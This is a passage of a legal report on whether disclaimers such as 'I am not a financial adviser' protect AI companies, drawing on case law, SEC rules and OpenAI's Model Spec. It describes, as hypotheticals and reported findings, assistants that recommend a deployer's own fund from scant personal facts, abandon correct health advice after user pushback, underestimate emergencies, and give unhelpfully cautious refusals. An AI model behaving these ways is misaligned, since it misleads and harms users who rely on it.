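The expert evidence is more awkward for AI companies. John McNulty, a lawyer who testified for the defence, said that a lawyer who turns down a case only has to tell the person so. But he accepted that a lawyer who gives an opinion on the merits of a medical claim must first check the hospital records and consult an expert. Miller argued that his remark was a refusal to take the case, but the jury saw it as an opinion. Similarly, an assistant that replies "I can't judge whether this fund suits you" is declining to advise, while one that replies "I'm not an adviser, but this fund suits you" is giving an opinion. To give that opinion, the assistant would first need to ask the saver about her debts, her other savings and when she will need the money.

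### A law firm's web form

Barton v. U.S. District Court, a 2005 federal appeals court decision, involved a written disclaimer. The plaintiffs' law firm had posted an online questionnaire for people who had taken the antidepressant Paxil, and Judge Kleinfeld noted in his opinion that the plaintiffs hadn't first met their lawyers in an office. According to eDiscovery Law's *Online Questionnaire Submitted by Prospective Clients Confidential Despite Waiver of Attorney-Client Relationship*, people who filled in the questionnaire had to agree that they were not requesting legal advice and that the form created no lawyer-client relationship. They then described their symptoms and medical histories in detail.

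The drug's manufacturer later demanded the forms of four plaintiffs, to compare their answers with their sworn testimony. Communications between lawyers and clients are normally confidential, but a trial judge ordered the firm to hand over the forms because of the disclaimers. The appeals court reversed the order. A layman visiting the website would probably have thought the firm was seeking clients, and the court refused to penalize the plaintiffs for the firm's ambiguous wording. It also read the disclaimer narrowly. The plaintiffs had agreed that they weren't *requesting* legal advice by sending the form, but they hadn't disclaimed the purpose of *securing* it later, and that purpose was enough to make the forms confidential.

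So the disclaimer didn't remove a protection that the form's questions had led people to expect, but it still had some effect. As The UCL Practitioner's *Recent 9th Circuit class action/attorney-client privilege opinion* (2005) explains, the forms didn't create a full lawyer-client relationship, which would have obliged the firm to, for example, file each person's claim before the deadline. McGuireWoods' *Ninth Circuit Addresses Interesting Internet Privilege Issue* calls the case a twist on the normal situation, in which a law firm relies on its own disclaimer. Here the opponent used the firm's disclaimer against the firm's clients, so a ruling for the plaintiffs didn't hurt the firm. A court might have been more hesitant if four people had sued the firm for ignoring their forms.

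A California ethics committee reached a similar result the same year, in the case of a law firm whose website invited visitors to describe their legal problem but made them agree that this created no "confidential relationship". The committee concluded that the firm still couldn't disclose what a visitor sent, because the disclaimer was "potentially confusing to a lay person", as quoted in a document from the American Inns of Court. Visitors might have thought it meant only that the firm hadn't yet agreed to represent them. Someone who reads "I am not a financial adviser" as a remark about licences makes the same kind of mistake.

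### Limiting the task without limiting the care

Disclaimers often combine a limit on the scope of a service with a limit on liability. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, treat the two separately. Rule 1.2(c) lets a lawyer limit the scope of the work if the limit is reasonable in the circumstances and the client gives informed consent, which requires the lawyer to explain the material risks and reasonable alternatives. Rule 1.8(h) bars a lawyer from agreeing in advance with a client to limit malpractice liability unless another lawyer represents the client in making that agreement.

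A lawyer and client can agree to limit the lawyer's work, but they normally can't agree in advance to waive liability for the lawyer's carelessness. Under the official comment on Rule 1.2, a client who wants only general information about a common and fairly simple problem can agree to a short phone call, if it allows enough time for advice the client can rely on. The lawyer must still be competent during the call. The comment on Rule 1.8 gives a practical reason for restricting waivers, which is that many clients can't judge whether one is wise before anything has gone wrong.

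A brokerage that followed these rules could limit its assistant to explaining what funds are and what they charge. It could not let the assistant recommend a fund and then rely on the opening disclaimer, because the recommendation would then be part of the task. The saver's disclaimer describes a narrower task than the one the assistant performed, which is a more precise objection than saying the disclaimer was hidden or dishonest.

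The rules don't bind brokerages, and even a lawyer who breaks them doesn't automatically owe the client damages. They are evidence of how one profession has long handled the problem. Some of the rules' strictness may come from a wish to protect lawyers' reputation as well as their clients.

A court can invalidate a provider's exclusion clause even when the clause contains no contradiction. In 1956, Hugo Tunkl had to sign a release to be admitted to a research hospital run by the University of California. The release freed the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence if it had chosen them carefully. Tunkl later sued over his treatment by two of its doctors, and a jury found that he knew, or should have known, what the release meant. In Tunkl v. Regents (1963), the Supreme Court of California still held the release invalid because the agreement affected the public interest.

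The court listed six features of such agreements and said that a transaction could qualify with only some of them. The business is a type that the public generally thinks suitable for regulation. Its service is important and often a practical necessity. It offers that service to anyone who meets its standards. It has much greater bargaining power than the customer. Its standard contract doesn't let the customer pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence. The customer or the customer's property is under its control and so exposed to its carelessness.

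The brokerage has several of these features. The state regulates it, it accepts almost anyone, and the saver couldn't pay more for an assistant without the exclusion. But stock tips are rarely a necessity, and she kept control of her money until she confirmed the order, whereas a patient under anaesthetic has no control over the treatment. California courts have often enforced waivers for gyms and other recreation, partly because people can easily do without them. A health assistant used by people who can't get to a doctor would come closer to Tunkl, though its users also decide for themselves whether to follow its advice.

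### When the advice is about investments

The saver's case involves investment advice, where American law already defines an adviser mainly by conduct. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is broadly anyone, regardless of what they call themselves, who is in the business of advising others for compensation about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Lowe v. SEC established that impersonal newsletters can fall outside this definition, but software can fall within it. Robo-advisers, automated services that build portfolios from an online questionnaire, register under the Act. In 2017 the SEC's staff reminded them that they owe clients the same fiduciary duty as other advisers and asked whether their questionnaires gathered enough information to support suitable advice.

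The Investment Advisers Act voids any contract term that binds a person to waive compliance with it. In 2019 the SEC explained that an adviser and client can shape the adviser's duty of loyalty and care by agreeing on a narrower service, but they can't waive it. For example, the SEC considered a term stating that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary to be inconsistent with the Act, even when the client is sophisticated.

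The SEC also considered hedge clauses, which purport to limit an adviser's liability. Some add that the client keeps any rights the law doesn't allow her to waive. Even with that addition, the SEC thought a clause that claimed to remove such rights would rarely, if ever, be acceptable for an ordinary retail client. A client who reads it may wrongly conclude that she can't sue, so the clause itself can mislead her. In 2022 the SEC fined one firm, Comprehensive Capital Management, $50,000 over a clause of this kind. The penalty was modest, but the SEC was treating a disclaimer as a possible cause of harm, which proponents of the consent argument rarely consider.

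The Act, however, excludes brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their business and who receive no special compensation for it. A brokerage that gives every customer the assistant for free could try to rely on this exclusion. The argument would be harder if it sold access through a subscription, since part of the fee might count as special compensation.

Even inside the exclusion, brokers have duties when they make recommendations. Since 2020 an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest has required them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a security. Whether a message is a recommendation depends on facts such as how closely it fits a particular customer and whether she could reasonably see it as a call to act. In 2001 the NASD, then the brokers' self-regulatory body, gave as one example of a recommendation an online tool that takes in a customer's age,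 finances and goals and displays particular securities she could buy. In the NASD's view, a broker couldn't use a disclaimer to avoid its duties if customers would reasonably see the message as a recommendation.

That example closely resembles the saver's conversation, and the regulator already accepts the conduct argument on this point. But she would still need another legal ground, such as negligence, to recover her 24,000 dollars. The SEC didn't intend Regulation Best Interest to give customers a new right to sue, and the Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can't claim damages under the Advisers Act, although they can cancel a contract that violates the Act and recover what they paid the adviser.

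### Does it matter that the assistant never accepted the role?

Miller and the people behind the Paxil form were lawyers, and the hospital in Tunkl was licensed to treat patients. An AI company can reply that professional duties should not extend to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because these defendants had all chosen a profession and its duties, while the assistant belongs to no profession and its developer has publicly declined to join one.

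The objection doesn't help the brokerage much, because the brokerage is a regulated firm in the same business where it denies advising. The objection is stronger for a developer whose product answers questions about everything. Even there, the law on unauthorised practice weakens it, because that law is aimed at people who never took on the role. Someone who gives legal advice for money without a licence can't defend herself by saying she isn't a lawyer, since that is part of the accusation. Saying "I am not a lawyer" may stop clients from believing they have hired one, but it doesn't make the advice lawful.

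In re Reynoso (2007) applied this to software. Jayson Reynoso paid for access to a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The program used the details he typed in to determine which form each item belonged on, select his exemptions (the property a bankrupt person may keep) and add the legal citations. The site's operator also advertised that the system knew the law. A federal appeals court held that the operator had practised law without a licence in California because the program gave personal guidance that went well beyond typing, even though that guidance was automated.

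The judges limited the decision to those facts and left open whether software alone could amount to practising law. The boasts mattered, so a modest product with a clear scope statement might fare better. Texas has gone the other way by statute, exempting software that carries a conspicuous disclaimer. Unauthorised-practice law has an awkward history, since it protects lawyers from cheaper competitors as well as the public from bad advice. It would be unwise to infer from Reynoso that every detailed answer about the law should be illegal.

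A breach of licensing law doesn't automatically lead to compensation, but courts have sometimes ordered it where an unlicensed person did a professional's work badly. In Biakanja v. Irving (1958), a California notary who wasn't a lawyer drew up a will leaving everything to the dead man's brother. The notary failed to have it properly witnessed, so it was invalid, and the brother inherited only an eighth of the estate. The Supreme Court of California held the notary liable for the brother's loss, for two reasons that didn't depend on the notary being a lawyer. He had taken on the task, and it was easy to foresee who would suffer if he did it carelessly.

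The objection still applies only to the standard of care. A company that has never claimed a doctor's skill may owe less care than a doctor would. But it must still take care appropriate to the reliance it invites, and a company that advertises its model's success in medical exams invites more reliance than one that doesn't.

### What an honest limit can still achieve

Scope statements can still be useful. *Client Confidentiality, Professional Privilege and Online Communication* concludes from Barton that lawyers should be able to avoid an unexpected duty by defining the relationship clearly and following their professional rules. The conduct argument is compatible with that advice, but adds that the product must act within the relationship as defined.

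Suppose a pension provider's assistant tells users that it can explain the tax rules but can't help anyone decide when to retire. A man asks whether he should stop work at 60. The assistant explains how the rules treat withdrawals at that age, repeats that it can't weigh up his decision, and offers him an appointment with a person who can. If he retires and runs short of money, he has little ground for complaint. The provider would still be responsible if the assistant had got the tax rules wrong, because it had offered to explain them.

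Such a limit is harder to enforce than to write, because a persistent user can often get an answer the company tried to prevent. Wong gives this as a reason not to let everything a chatbot produces define the company's duty. A man who spent an hour tricking the pension assistant into telling him to retire could hardly claim that the provider had invited him to rely on that advice. The relevant conduct is therefore what the company designed the product to do, or should have expected it to do in ordinary use. The saver was using the product in an ordinary way, by asking a plain question in the place the brokerage had provided for it.

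### Signs of advisory conduct

The cases suggest several features to look for in a conversation. The first two determine whether it is advisory, and the others affect how much weight a disclaimer can still carry.

- The assistant takes in personal facts. It asked for the saver's age and the amount of her savings, which made the answer look personal. The Paxil form shows how detailed questions can create an expectation that a line of small print doesn't remove.
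- It makes a specific recommendation. The assistant named a fund and an amount, so she had only to confirm the order. An explanation of how sector funds differ from broader ones would have left the decision with her.
- It reassures the user. The saver's assistant didn't do this. If it had added that the fund was a safe choice at her age, it would have contradicted any warning about risk, and the brokerage's case would be much worse.
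- It discourages other advice. This is also absent from her conversation, although the assistant didn't suggest a second opinion either, and Miller's alleged failure to do so counted against him in Togstad. An assistant that told her she didn't need to pay for an adviser would have undermined the main protection a disclaimer is supposed to prompt.
- The deployer gains if the user follows the recommendation. The brokerage sells the fund. Gain alone doesn't turn information into advice, since newspapers profit from their articles too, but it makes it harder for the brokerage to present the recommendation as a free and casual suggestion.

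## The case that a warning cannot replace a safer product

The arguments from consent and from conduct both treat an assistant's reply as advice given to a listener. But an assistant is also a product that a company designs, tests and supplies to millions of people. American courts judge products by a different standard, asking whether the product was reasonably safe when it reached the user. On this view, a disclaimer is one of several safety measures, and often a weak one.

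Suppose a company sells a food processor whose blades keep spinning when the lid comes off, and puts a sticker on the bowl telling people to keep their fingers out. Most cooks would usually obey the sticker. But if a cheap switch could have stopped the blades, few people would think the sticker was enough, even if the cook who lost a fingertip had read it that morning.

The cook could bring two kinds of claim. A *failure to warn* means the maker gave a poor warning of a danger or none at all. A *design defect* is a flaw in how the maker planned the product, and the injured person usually has to point to a reasonable safer alternative that would have reduced the harm. The missing switch would be a design defect, so the cook can complain about it even if the sticker was an excellent warning.

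### What makes a warning adequate

A manufacturer must warn users about dangers that it should foresee and that they are unlikely to know about. The details vary by state, but the warning generally must catch the user's attention, make sense to an ordinary person, and convey how serious the danger is and how to avoid it.

A truthful label can still be an inadequate warning. In *Spruill v. Boyle-Midway*, a federal appeals case from 1962, a baby died after swallowing furniture polish. The label warned in large letters that the polish could catch fire, but mentioned the danger of swallowing it only in smaller print. The court held the manufacturer liable. It called an inadequate warning "as complete a violation of its duty" as no warning at all, in a passage that a dissenting judge later quoted in *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz*, a Texas case.

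"I am not a doctor" is a weak warning because it names no danger and gives no instruction, and "AI can make mistakes" is too vague to be much better. A person who keeps feeling dizzy would benefit much more from a sentence telling him to go to hospital today if he has also fainted, had chest pain or passed black stools.

A company can't solve the problem by listing every danger, though. Bexis (2014), on a blog about defending drug and medical device makers, collects rulings against excessive warnings. In one, Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products (1988), a federal appeals court observed that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item". This is a good reason to keep the label on a gas cylinder short. It is a weaker excuse for an AI company, because an assistant can give each user the one warning that matters to them, while a printed label has to suit every buyer. But the assistant can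 only do this well if it has enough information about the user, and that depends on how the company designed it.

### From comment j to comment l

Much of American product law comes from the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow them but don't have to. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, made sellers liable for dangerously defective products even if they had taken care. But under comment j, a note attached to that section, a seller who gave a warning could "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that was safe for anyone who followed its warning was not defective.

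Some courts also used this assumption to help injured people. If a seller had given no warning, these courts presumed the user would have obeyed a proper one, so the injured person didn't have to prove it. But comment j was close to a complete defence for a seller who had given a clear warning.

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court rejected the defence that a warning can replace a safer product, even though the warning in that case was very clear. Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch Goodrich tyre exploded as he was fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim. A yellow and red label, with a picture of a worker being thrown into the air, told users never to combine those sizes and never to lean over the tyre while inflating it. Martinez did both. He thought the rim was 16 inches because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it, and his employer hadn't given him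 a working tyre-mounting machine.

Martinez's complaint was about the bead, the ring of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim, not the label. An expert testified that Goodrich's type of bead tended to break when the tyre and rim were different sizes, and that a stronger one would have prevented the injury. Goodyear had used a similar stronger bead in some tyres since 1977, and Goodrich adopted one in 1991, a year after it made this tyre. The jury blamed Goodrich entirely and put the damages at 5.5 million dollars, before a deduction for a settlement with other companies. The state's highest court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective.

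It relied on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute had just published. Comment l to section 2 says that when a company can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must generally do so rather than give a warning that leaves much of the risk in place: "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design."

The new Restatement's notes cite Howard Latin, a law professor whose *Good Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994) had criticised comment j. Latin used research on how people think to argue that warnings should supplement a reasonably safe design and never replace it. People have limited attention, forget, and misjudge whether a warning applies to them, so even a well-written warning will fail with some careful users. An engineer for Goodrich had conceded at trial that people may miss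 a warning but will always encounter the design.

The Restatement's example is a worker who loses his balance while jumping onto a moving garbage truck and gets his foot caught in the compactor, beside a large red sign telling him to keep his feet away. This is a poor comparison for most uses of an AI assistant, since a user has time to think and doesn't follow advice by accident. Martinez is a better comparison. His label warned about mismatched sizes, but it couldn't help him because he was wrong about the size he had. Similarly, "see a doctor about anything serious" can't help a man who is asking the assistant because he doesn't know whether his symptoms are serious.

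The strictness of comment l is still open to argument. Its wording suggests that a reasonable safer design always takes priority over a warning. Ausness, in *When Warnings Alone Won't Do*, reads it more mildly, treating an adequate warning as one factor for a jury to weigh, and the Texas judges took the same approach. The dissenters in Martinez would have ruled for Goodrich because its label was clear and there had been few reported accidents with tyres that carried it. The majority thought those accident figures might persuade many juries but did not settle the matter. Not every court has had to choose, and *Remove Child Before Washing*, a 2021 bar journal article, still describes an obvious conflict between the two comments.

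Even the strict reading doesn't require the safest possible product. Under comment l, adequate warnings are normally enough when no reasonable alternative design exists. The Texas Supreme Court added that the injured person must show that the safer design's benefits outweigh its costs and any loss of usefulness. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) also defends people's interest in being able to buy cheaper, less safe products. This is the consent argument again. It works well for someone choosing between a basic ladder and a sturdier one, but less well where the safer version would cost almost nothing, because the buyer then gains little by going without it.

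### Exclusion clauses and injured people

An exclusion clause doesn't make a product safer, so a company can't present it as a safety measure. The company can only argue that the buyer agreed to it, and American courts have long been unwilling to accept that defense when a consumer product injures someone.

In the classic case, Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth, and ten days later the steering wheel spun in his wife Helen's hands and the car crashed. According to Quimbee's *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc*, small print on the back of the contract limited the dealer's liability to replacing defective parts, and the car was too badly damaged to tell whether the steering had been faulty. Justice Francis, who wrote the opinion on appeal, says the trial judge dismissed the negligence claims. That left the implied warranty of merchantability, a promise implied by law that goods sold are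 fit for their ordinary use.

New Jersey's highest court ruled for the Henningsens in 1960. According to Odgers in *Sales*, the court held that the disclaimer was invalid because it was against public policy, and that the warranty protected the buyer's family and others who used the car with his consent. Helen Henningsen hadn't signed anything, and her husband, who had, couldn't have found better terms at another dealer because the main American carmakers all used the same standard warranty.

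Section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, lets a seller limit or exclude consequential damages (losses that follow from a defect, such as medical bills) unless the limit is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. A limit on these damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, but a limit on damages for commercial loss is not.

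This section of the Code has two limitations. It applies to goods, and an online assistant may not count as goods. It also governs limits on what a buyer can recover, while another part of the Code lets sellers disclaim implied warranties altogether, for instance by selling something "as is". Product liability law largely addresses the second limitation. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a contract term doesn't bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim when a new product injures someone. If a court treated an assistant as a product and found its design defective, a cap like the one in OpenAI's terms would probably not limit what an injured patient could recover.

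### Four safer designs for a man who keeps feeling dizzy

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a health assistant that he has felt dizzy three times this week, each time when he stood up. He takes ibuprofen every day for a bad knee, and his stools have turned black. He mentions neither because he sees no connection, but together they suggest that his stomach is bleeding. The assistant replies that it is not a doctor, that dizziness on standing is common and usually harmless, and that he should drink more water. He follows this advice and collapses two days later.

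Asking about danger signs would probably have helped him most. A single question about fainting, chest pain and black stools would have led him to mention his stools, the fact that mattered. The sentence "I am not a doctor" gave him no reason to mention them. *AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes an Oxford Internet Institute trial with more than 1,200 participants, in which people using chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time. The chatbots reached the correct diagnosis in 94 percent of cases when researchers gave them the full clinical details directly. The firm blames the gap largely on users who left out symptoms and chatbots that didn't ask about them. Companies have since replaced the models in that trial, and newer ones may ask more questions.

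This design conflicts with the conduct argument, which treats collecting personal facts as a sign of advising. A company worried only about looking like an adviser might remove the questions, which would make its assistant more dangerous. A sensible court would distinguish between asking questions to find out whether someone needs a doctor and asking them in order to take the doctor's place.

*Urging care at a set threshold* means deciding in advance which answers should lead to which advice. Black stools with dizziness might mean hospital today, and three dizzy spells with no danger signs might mean an appointment this week. The *Curbside Chatbots* audit found that most health answers already include advice to consult a professional, but users can learn very little from such common advice about when to go. The level of the threshold also matters. If two in every hundred people with repeated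 dizziness needed urgent treatment, an assistant that sent them all to hospital would cause 98 wasted trips for every hundred people, and users would soon learn to ignore it. If the threshold were too high, the assistant would miss people like this man. A Mount Sinai evaluation, which ArentFox Schiff also describes, found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of genuine emergencies. The figure comes from a structured test and may not match the rate in ordinary use, but it suggests that the threshold could have been much better.

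The man might get the right advice and then argue with it. He writes the next day that it's probably the heat, and thirty messages later the assistant agrees. This is plausible, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. *Holding to the advice* would prevent the assistant from giving in. The developer could have a separate program record the unexplained danger sign and repeat the advice until he says that someone has examined him. An opening disclaimer also weakens as the conversation goes on, because by the thirtieth message it is far up the screen. In Winters v. OpenAI, filed in California in July 2026, the plaintiff alleges that the disclaimers diminished over time.

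As the simplest change, the assistant could wait to reassure the man until he had answered the questions about danger signs. "Usually harmless" is true of dizziness in general, but he heard it as a judgment about himself, and "I am not a doctor" didn't correct that impression. The assistant shouldn't withhold reassurance from everyone, since anxious people benefit from hearing that most dizziness is harmless.

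All of these designs let the assistant discuss health, which makes them easier to defend as reasonable alternatives. The plaintiff in Winters wants more drastic changes, including hard-coded refusals to diagnose and a system that automatically ends conversations in medical emergencies. Ending the conversation could itself cause harm, because the assistant might otherwise have persuaded a bleeding man to go to hospital. Under the Texas test, the plaintiff would have to show that the change did more good than harm.

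Such comparisons are easier with software than with tyres. An expert could run the same thousand conversations through the existing assistant and a modified one, and count how often each told the right people to go to hospital. The man would still have to show that he would have gone if the assistant had told him to.

A good warning is still useful for the risks that remain after a redesign. No redesign would let a chat assistant feel his abdomen or test his blood, so it could tell him, "I can't examine you, so if you feel worse tonight, call an ambulance even if my questions turned up nothing."

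### Whether advice is a product

An AI company can reply that strict product liability was made for tyres and food processors, and that a health assistant supplies only words. Several courts have refused to treat words as a product.

In 1988 some mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They became critically ill and needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) ruled for the publisher. He reasoned that a book as a physical object may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. He also thought many authors would be afraid to write if they were liable for injuries even when they had been careful. The injured readers suggested a narrower rule covering only books of instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed thought no one could draw that line clearly.

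The readers also argued that the publisher should at least have warned them not to rely fully on the book. Sneed rejected this too, because the publisher couldn't have known what to warn about without checking the text, and it had no duty to check. Putnam bought finished copies from a British company and sold them in America, and had neither written nor edited the book.

A European case ended in much the same way. An Austrian newspaper printed a herbal remedy for rheumatic pain that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused her severe pain. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was only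 the medium for it. *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, a commentary on the case, notes that the EU directive then in force applied only to movable things. The EU has since adopted a new directive that expressly covers software.

Courts have ruled the other way on aeronautical charts. On a snowy night in December 1972, a jet approaching Adirondack Airport in New York hit Johnson Hill, killing everyone on board. Jeppesen, the company that made the chart, had left out the 2,257-foot hill and shown a nearby 1,991-foot hill instead. The plane was flying at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear the hill on the chart. Jeppesen had instructed its staff in its own manual to show the highest points.

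In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co*, a jury put all the fault on a flight crew that had descended below the legal minimum altitude. Justice Gates (1985) sent the case back because the trial judge should have let the jury consider strict product liability for Jeppesen's chart, which omitted a hill. He wrote that a manufacturer has to allow for some foreseeable misuse, and that adding the hill would apparently have been easy and cheap. He quoted an earlier federal decision that treated Jeppesen's charts as products because the company mass-produced them, unlike data supplied under "individually-tailored service arrangements".

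An AI assistant has something in common with both groups:

| Feature | Mushroom guide and newspaper column | Approach chart | Health assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Prose | Technical data in graphic form | Prose, written on request |
| Company's part in the content | Putnam sold a text that others had written and edited. | Jeppesen compiled the chart under its own design rules. | The developer trains the model, and the deployer sets it up. |
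| Fit to the user | Every reader gets the same text. | Every pilot gets the same chart. | Each user gets a different reply from the same system. |
| Use | The reader applies general information to her own case. | The pilot steers by it. | The user often gets an answer about his own case and acts on it. |

The companies' best point, in the row on fit, is that a personal reply looks like a tailored service. The chart decisions don't cover such services, and the Court of Justice of the European Union says they belong under separate rules. But the model, its safety rules and the questions it omits are the same for everyone, much as one wrong chart misleads every pilot who flies to that airport. In distinguishing charts from books, Sneed compared a chart to a compass and added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be similar. However, he made that remark in passing in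 1991 and did not have text-generating software in mind.

An injured user would do better to complain about a feature of the system than about a false sentence. The complaint that it never asks about danger signs describes a design that a company could test and change, and it doesn't make anyone liable for publishing an idea. A court would have to watch for claims that merely relabel a wrong answer as a design defect. Otherwise, the mushroom hunters could have said that their book was defectively designed because it lacked a better picture. A court could check whether the same fault appears across many conversations and whether the developer could fix it without suppressing any particular opinion. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) recounts that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the Character AI app to proceed.

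A company that won this argument could still face a negligence claim. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that fault-based liability might apply to the horseradish column. Sneed saw no duty for a publisher that merely passed on a book, but he contrasted such a publisher with Good Housekeeping magazine, which a California court had held liable after it examined a product and endorsed it with its seal. A developer that tests its model on medical questions and advertises the scores is closer to Good Housekeeping than to Putnam.

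### Why the saver has a harder case

The man with the bleeding stomach has a bodily injury, but the saver has lost only money, and product liability law mostly excludes claims like hers. Section 402A covers "physical harm" to people or their property, and the Restatement (Third), which Ausness quotes, refers to "harm to persons or property". Her 24,000 dollars doesn't count as damaged property, because she bought shares that fell in value and nothing she owned was broken or burnt.

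One reason for this limit is that a financial error can spread to an enormous number of people. Another is that contracts and financial regulation already deal with many such losses. Investors have also had little success with claims over published information. Sneed cites a 1989 decision that investors who relied on inaccurate financial publications could not recover their losses, and another in which the Wall Street Journal was not liable for wrongly describing some bonds. However, those publications did not ask readers about their savings or sell them the bonds.

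It is also harder to show that a different design would have been safer for her. Doctors broadly agree that black stools with dizziness need urgent attention, and they can check afterwards whether a patient was bleeding. Advising her to spread her money across many industries would have been more prudent, but in some years the sector fund would have made her richer. So she would have to defend the safer design by pointing to the risks it avoided.

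Comment l may still help her indirectly. In a negligence claim, a court has to decide what reasonable care required of the brokerage, and the brokerage could have stopped its assistant from naming products after only two questions. If that was cheap, the sentence "I am not a financial adviser" is a poor excuse for not doing it. But she would first have to persuade the court that the brokerage owed her a duty of care for a purely financial loss, and product liability law doesn't help her with that.

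## What developers instruct their assistants to say, and what the assistants do

To show it took reasonable care, a company can point to the rules it wrote for its own product. A *model specification* is a developer's published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution.

Both companies take roughly the position that an assistant should inform people fully, state its limits briefly and leave the decision to them. This draws on both sides of the dispute over the saver. Like the consent argument, it relies on adults to choose for themselves, but the companies also ask the model to withhold some kinds of advice, which would be unnecessary if a disclaimer were enough. The best reason for the position is that someone who can't afford a lawyer gains nothing from an assistant that only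 tells her to hire one.

### OpenAI's rule on regulated advice

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a rule headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Under this rule, the assistant should give people information on legal, medical, financial and other sensitive topics "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should also include a concise disclaimer saying that it is not a professional in that field "and/or" recommending qualified help when appropriate. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT separately asks all users to check important facts, and that users shouldn't rely solely on a reply in these situations.

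OpenAI's "and/or" makes the scope statement optional, so a reply can comply by sending the user to a doctor without saying "I am not a doctor."

OpenAI's list of risks helps explain the rule. It includes errors in carrying out a task, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, and OpenAI hopes to reduce their impact partly by giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. Leaving the decision to the user is therefore meant partly as a safeguard against the model's mistakes. That safeguard works only if the user can spot the mistake, and a patient who asks about a dose probably doesn't know the right one. OpenAI also lists protecting itself "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals for the document. This is a normal goal for a company, but it means the rule isn't neutral evidence of what is best for users.

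OpenAI's rule depends heavily on the word "definitive". Suppose the saver's assistant had told her, "For someone your age, this sector fund looks like a strong choice, though you may want to ask a professional." This answer is hedged and includes a referral, so it arguably isn't definitive, but it is still a personal recommendation. The conduct argument is about whether the advice fits a particular person, while the rule is more about how firmly the assistant gives it. A company could follow the rule by softening its assistant's tone, and the saver would still buy the same fund.

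### Who can switch the rule off

OpenAI gives each instruction in the Spec a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system-level one. The three lower levels are developer, user and guideline, and the advice rule is at the developer level. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer that builds on its models, which is usually what this report calls a deployer. A deployer can explicitly override the advice rule, but a user can't.

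If the brokerage's assistant ran on an OpenAI model, the Spec would therefore allow the brokerage to tell it to drop the disclaimers and recommend funds by name. A customer who typed "I know you're not an adviser, just tell me what to buy" couldn't waive the same rule. This is odd from the point of view of consent, since the customer bears the risk and the brokerage sells the funds.

Giving deployers this power makes sense when, for example, a hospital builds a tool for its own doctors, who don't need to be repeatedly told to see a doctor. OpenAI gives the broader reason that companies that restrict their users too much will lose business to competitors. That may be true of an assistant that annoys people with refusals, but the saver's brokerage had an assistant that recommended the house fund too readily. Competition is much less likely to correct that fault, because customers may enjoy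 using the assistant until the fund falls.

OpenAI has committed not to let customisation or personalisation in ChatGPT override any principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. It encourages deployers to do the same but doesn't require it, though they must still follow its usage policies. The same model could therefore handle the same question differently in ChatGPT and in a brokerage's app.

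### The shares and the dizziness

OpenAI illustrates the rule with two examples. In one, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. The assistant violates the rule by opening with "I'm not a licensed financial advisor", declining to discuss specific stocks and mentioning that investors should consider their goals, timeline and tolerance for risk. OpenAI doesn't explain why this is a violation, but the likely reason is that the user learns almost nothing.

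In the compliant reply, the assistant also gives a disclaimer, "I can't give direct financial advice". It then says that broad index funds serve most people's goals better than individual stocks, suggests speaking to a licensed professional, and offers to look up analysts' reports and set out the case for and against Acme.

OpenAI takes a similar view of a much more serious conversation, in which a user says he may kill himself. It treats a reply that starts "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" as a violation, even though the reply then gives him a helpline. In both cases, what the assistant says about its limits is true, but OpenAI still regards the reply as a failure.

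The compliant reply about Acme steers the user, because someone who asks whether to buy a share and hears that most people do better with index funds has more or less been told "probably not". But the reply is easy to defend. The remark is true for most people, it uses no facts about the user, it names no product, and OpenAI doesn't sell index funds. It is much like the impersonal newsletters in Lowe v. SEC. The saver's assistant used her age and savings to recommend a particular fund that the brokerage sold, so the example does little to support the brokerage's defense.

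The compliant reply ends by offering to discuss what got the user interested in Acme. Suppose she answers that she is 61, has $80,000 in savings and wants to retire in four years. The assistant's task is now harder, because it can explain the risks in light of those facts or tell her what to do, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Both of OpenAI's examples stop after a single reply, so they don't show how the assistant should respond when general information turns into personal advice.

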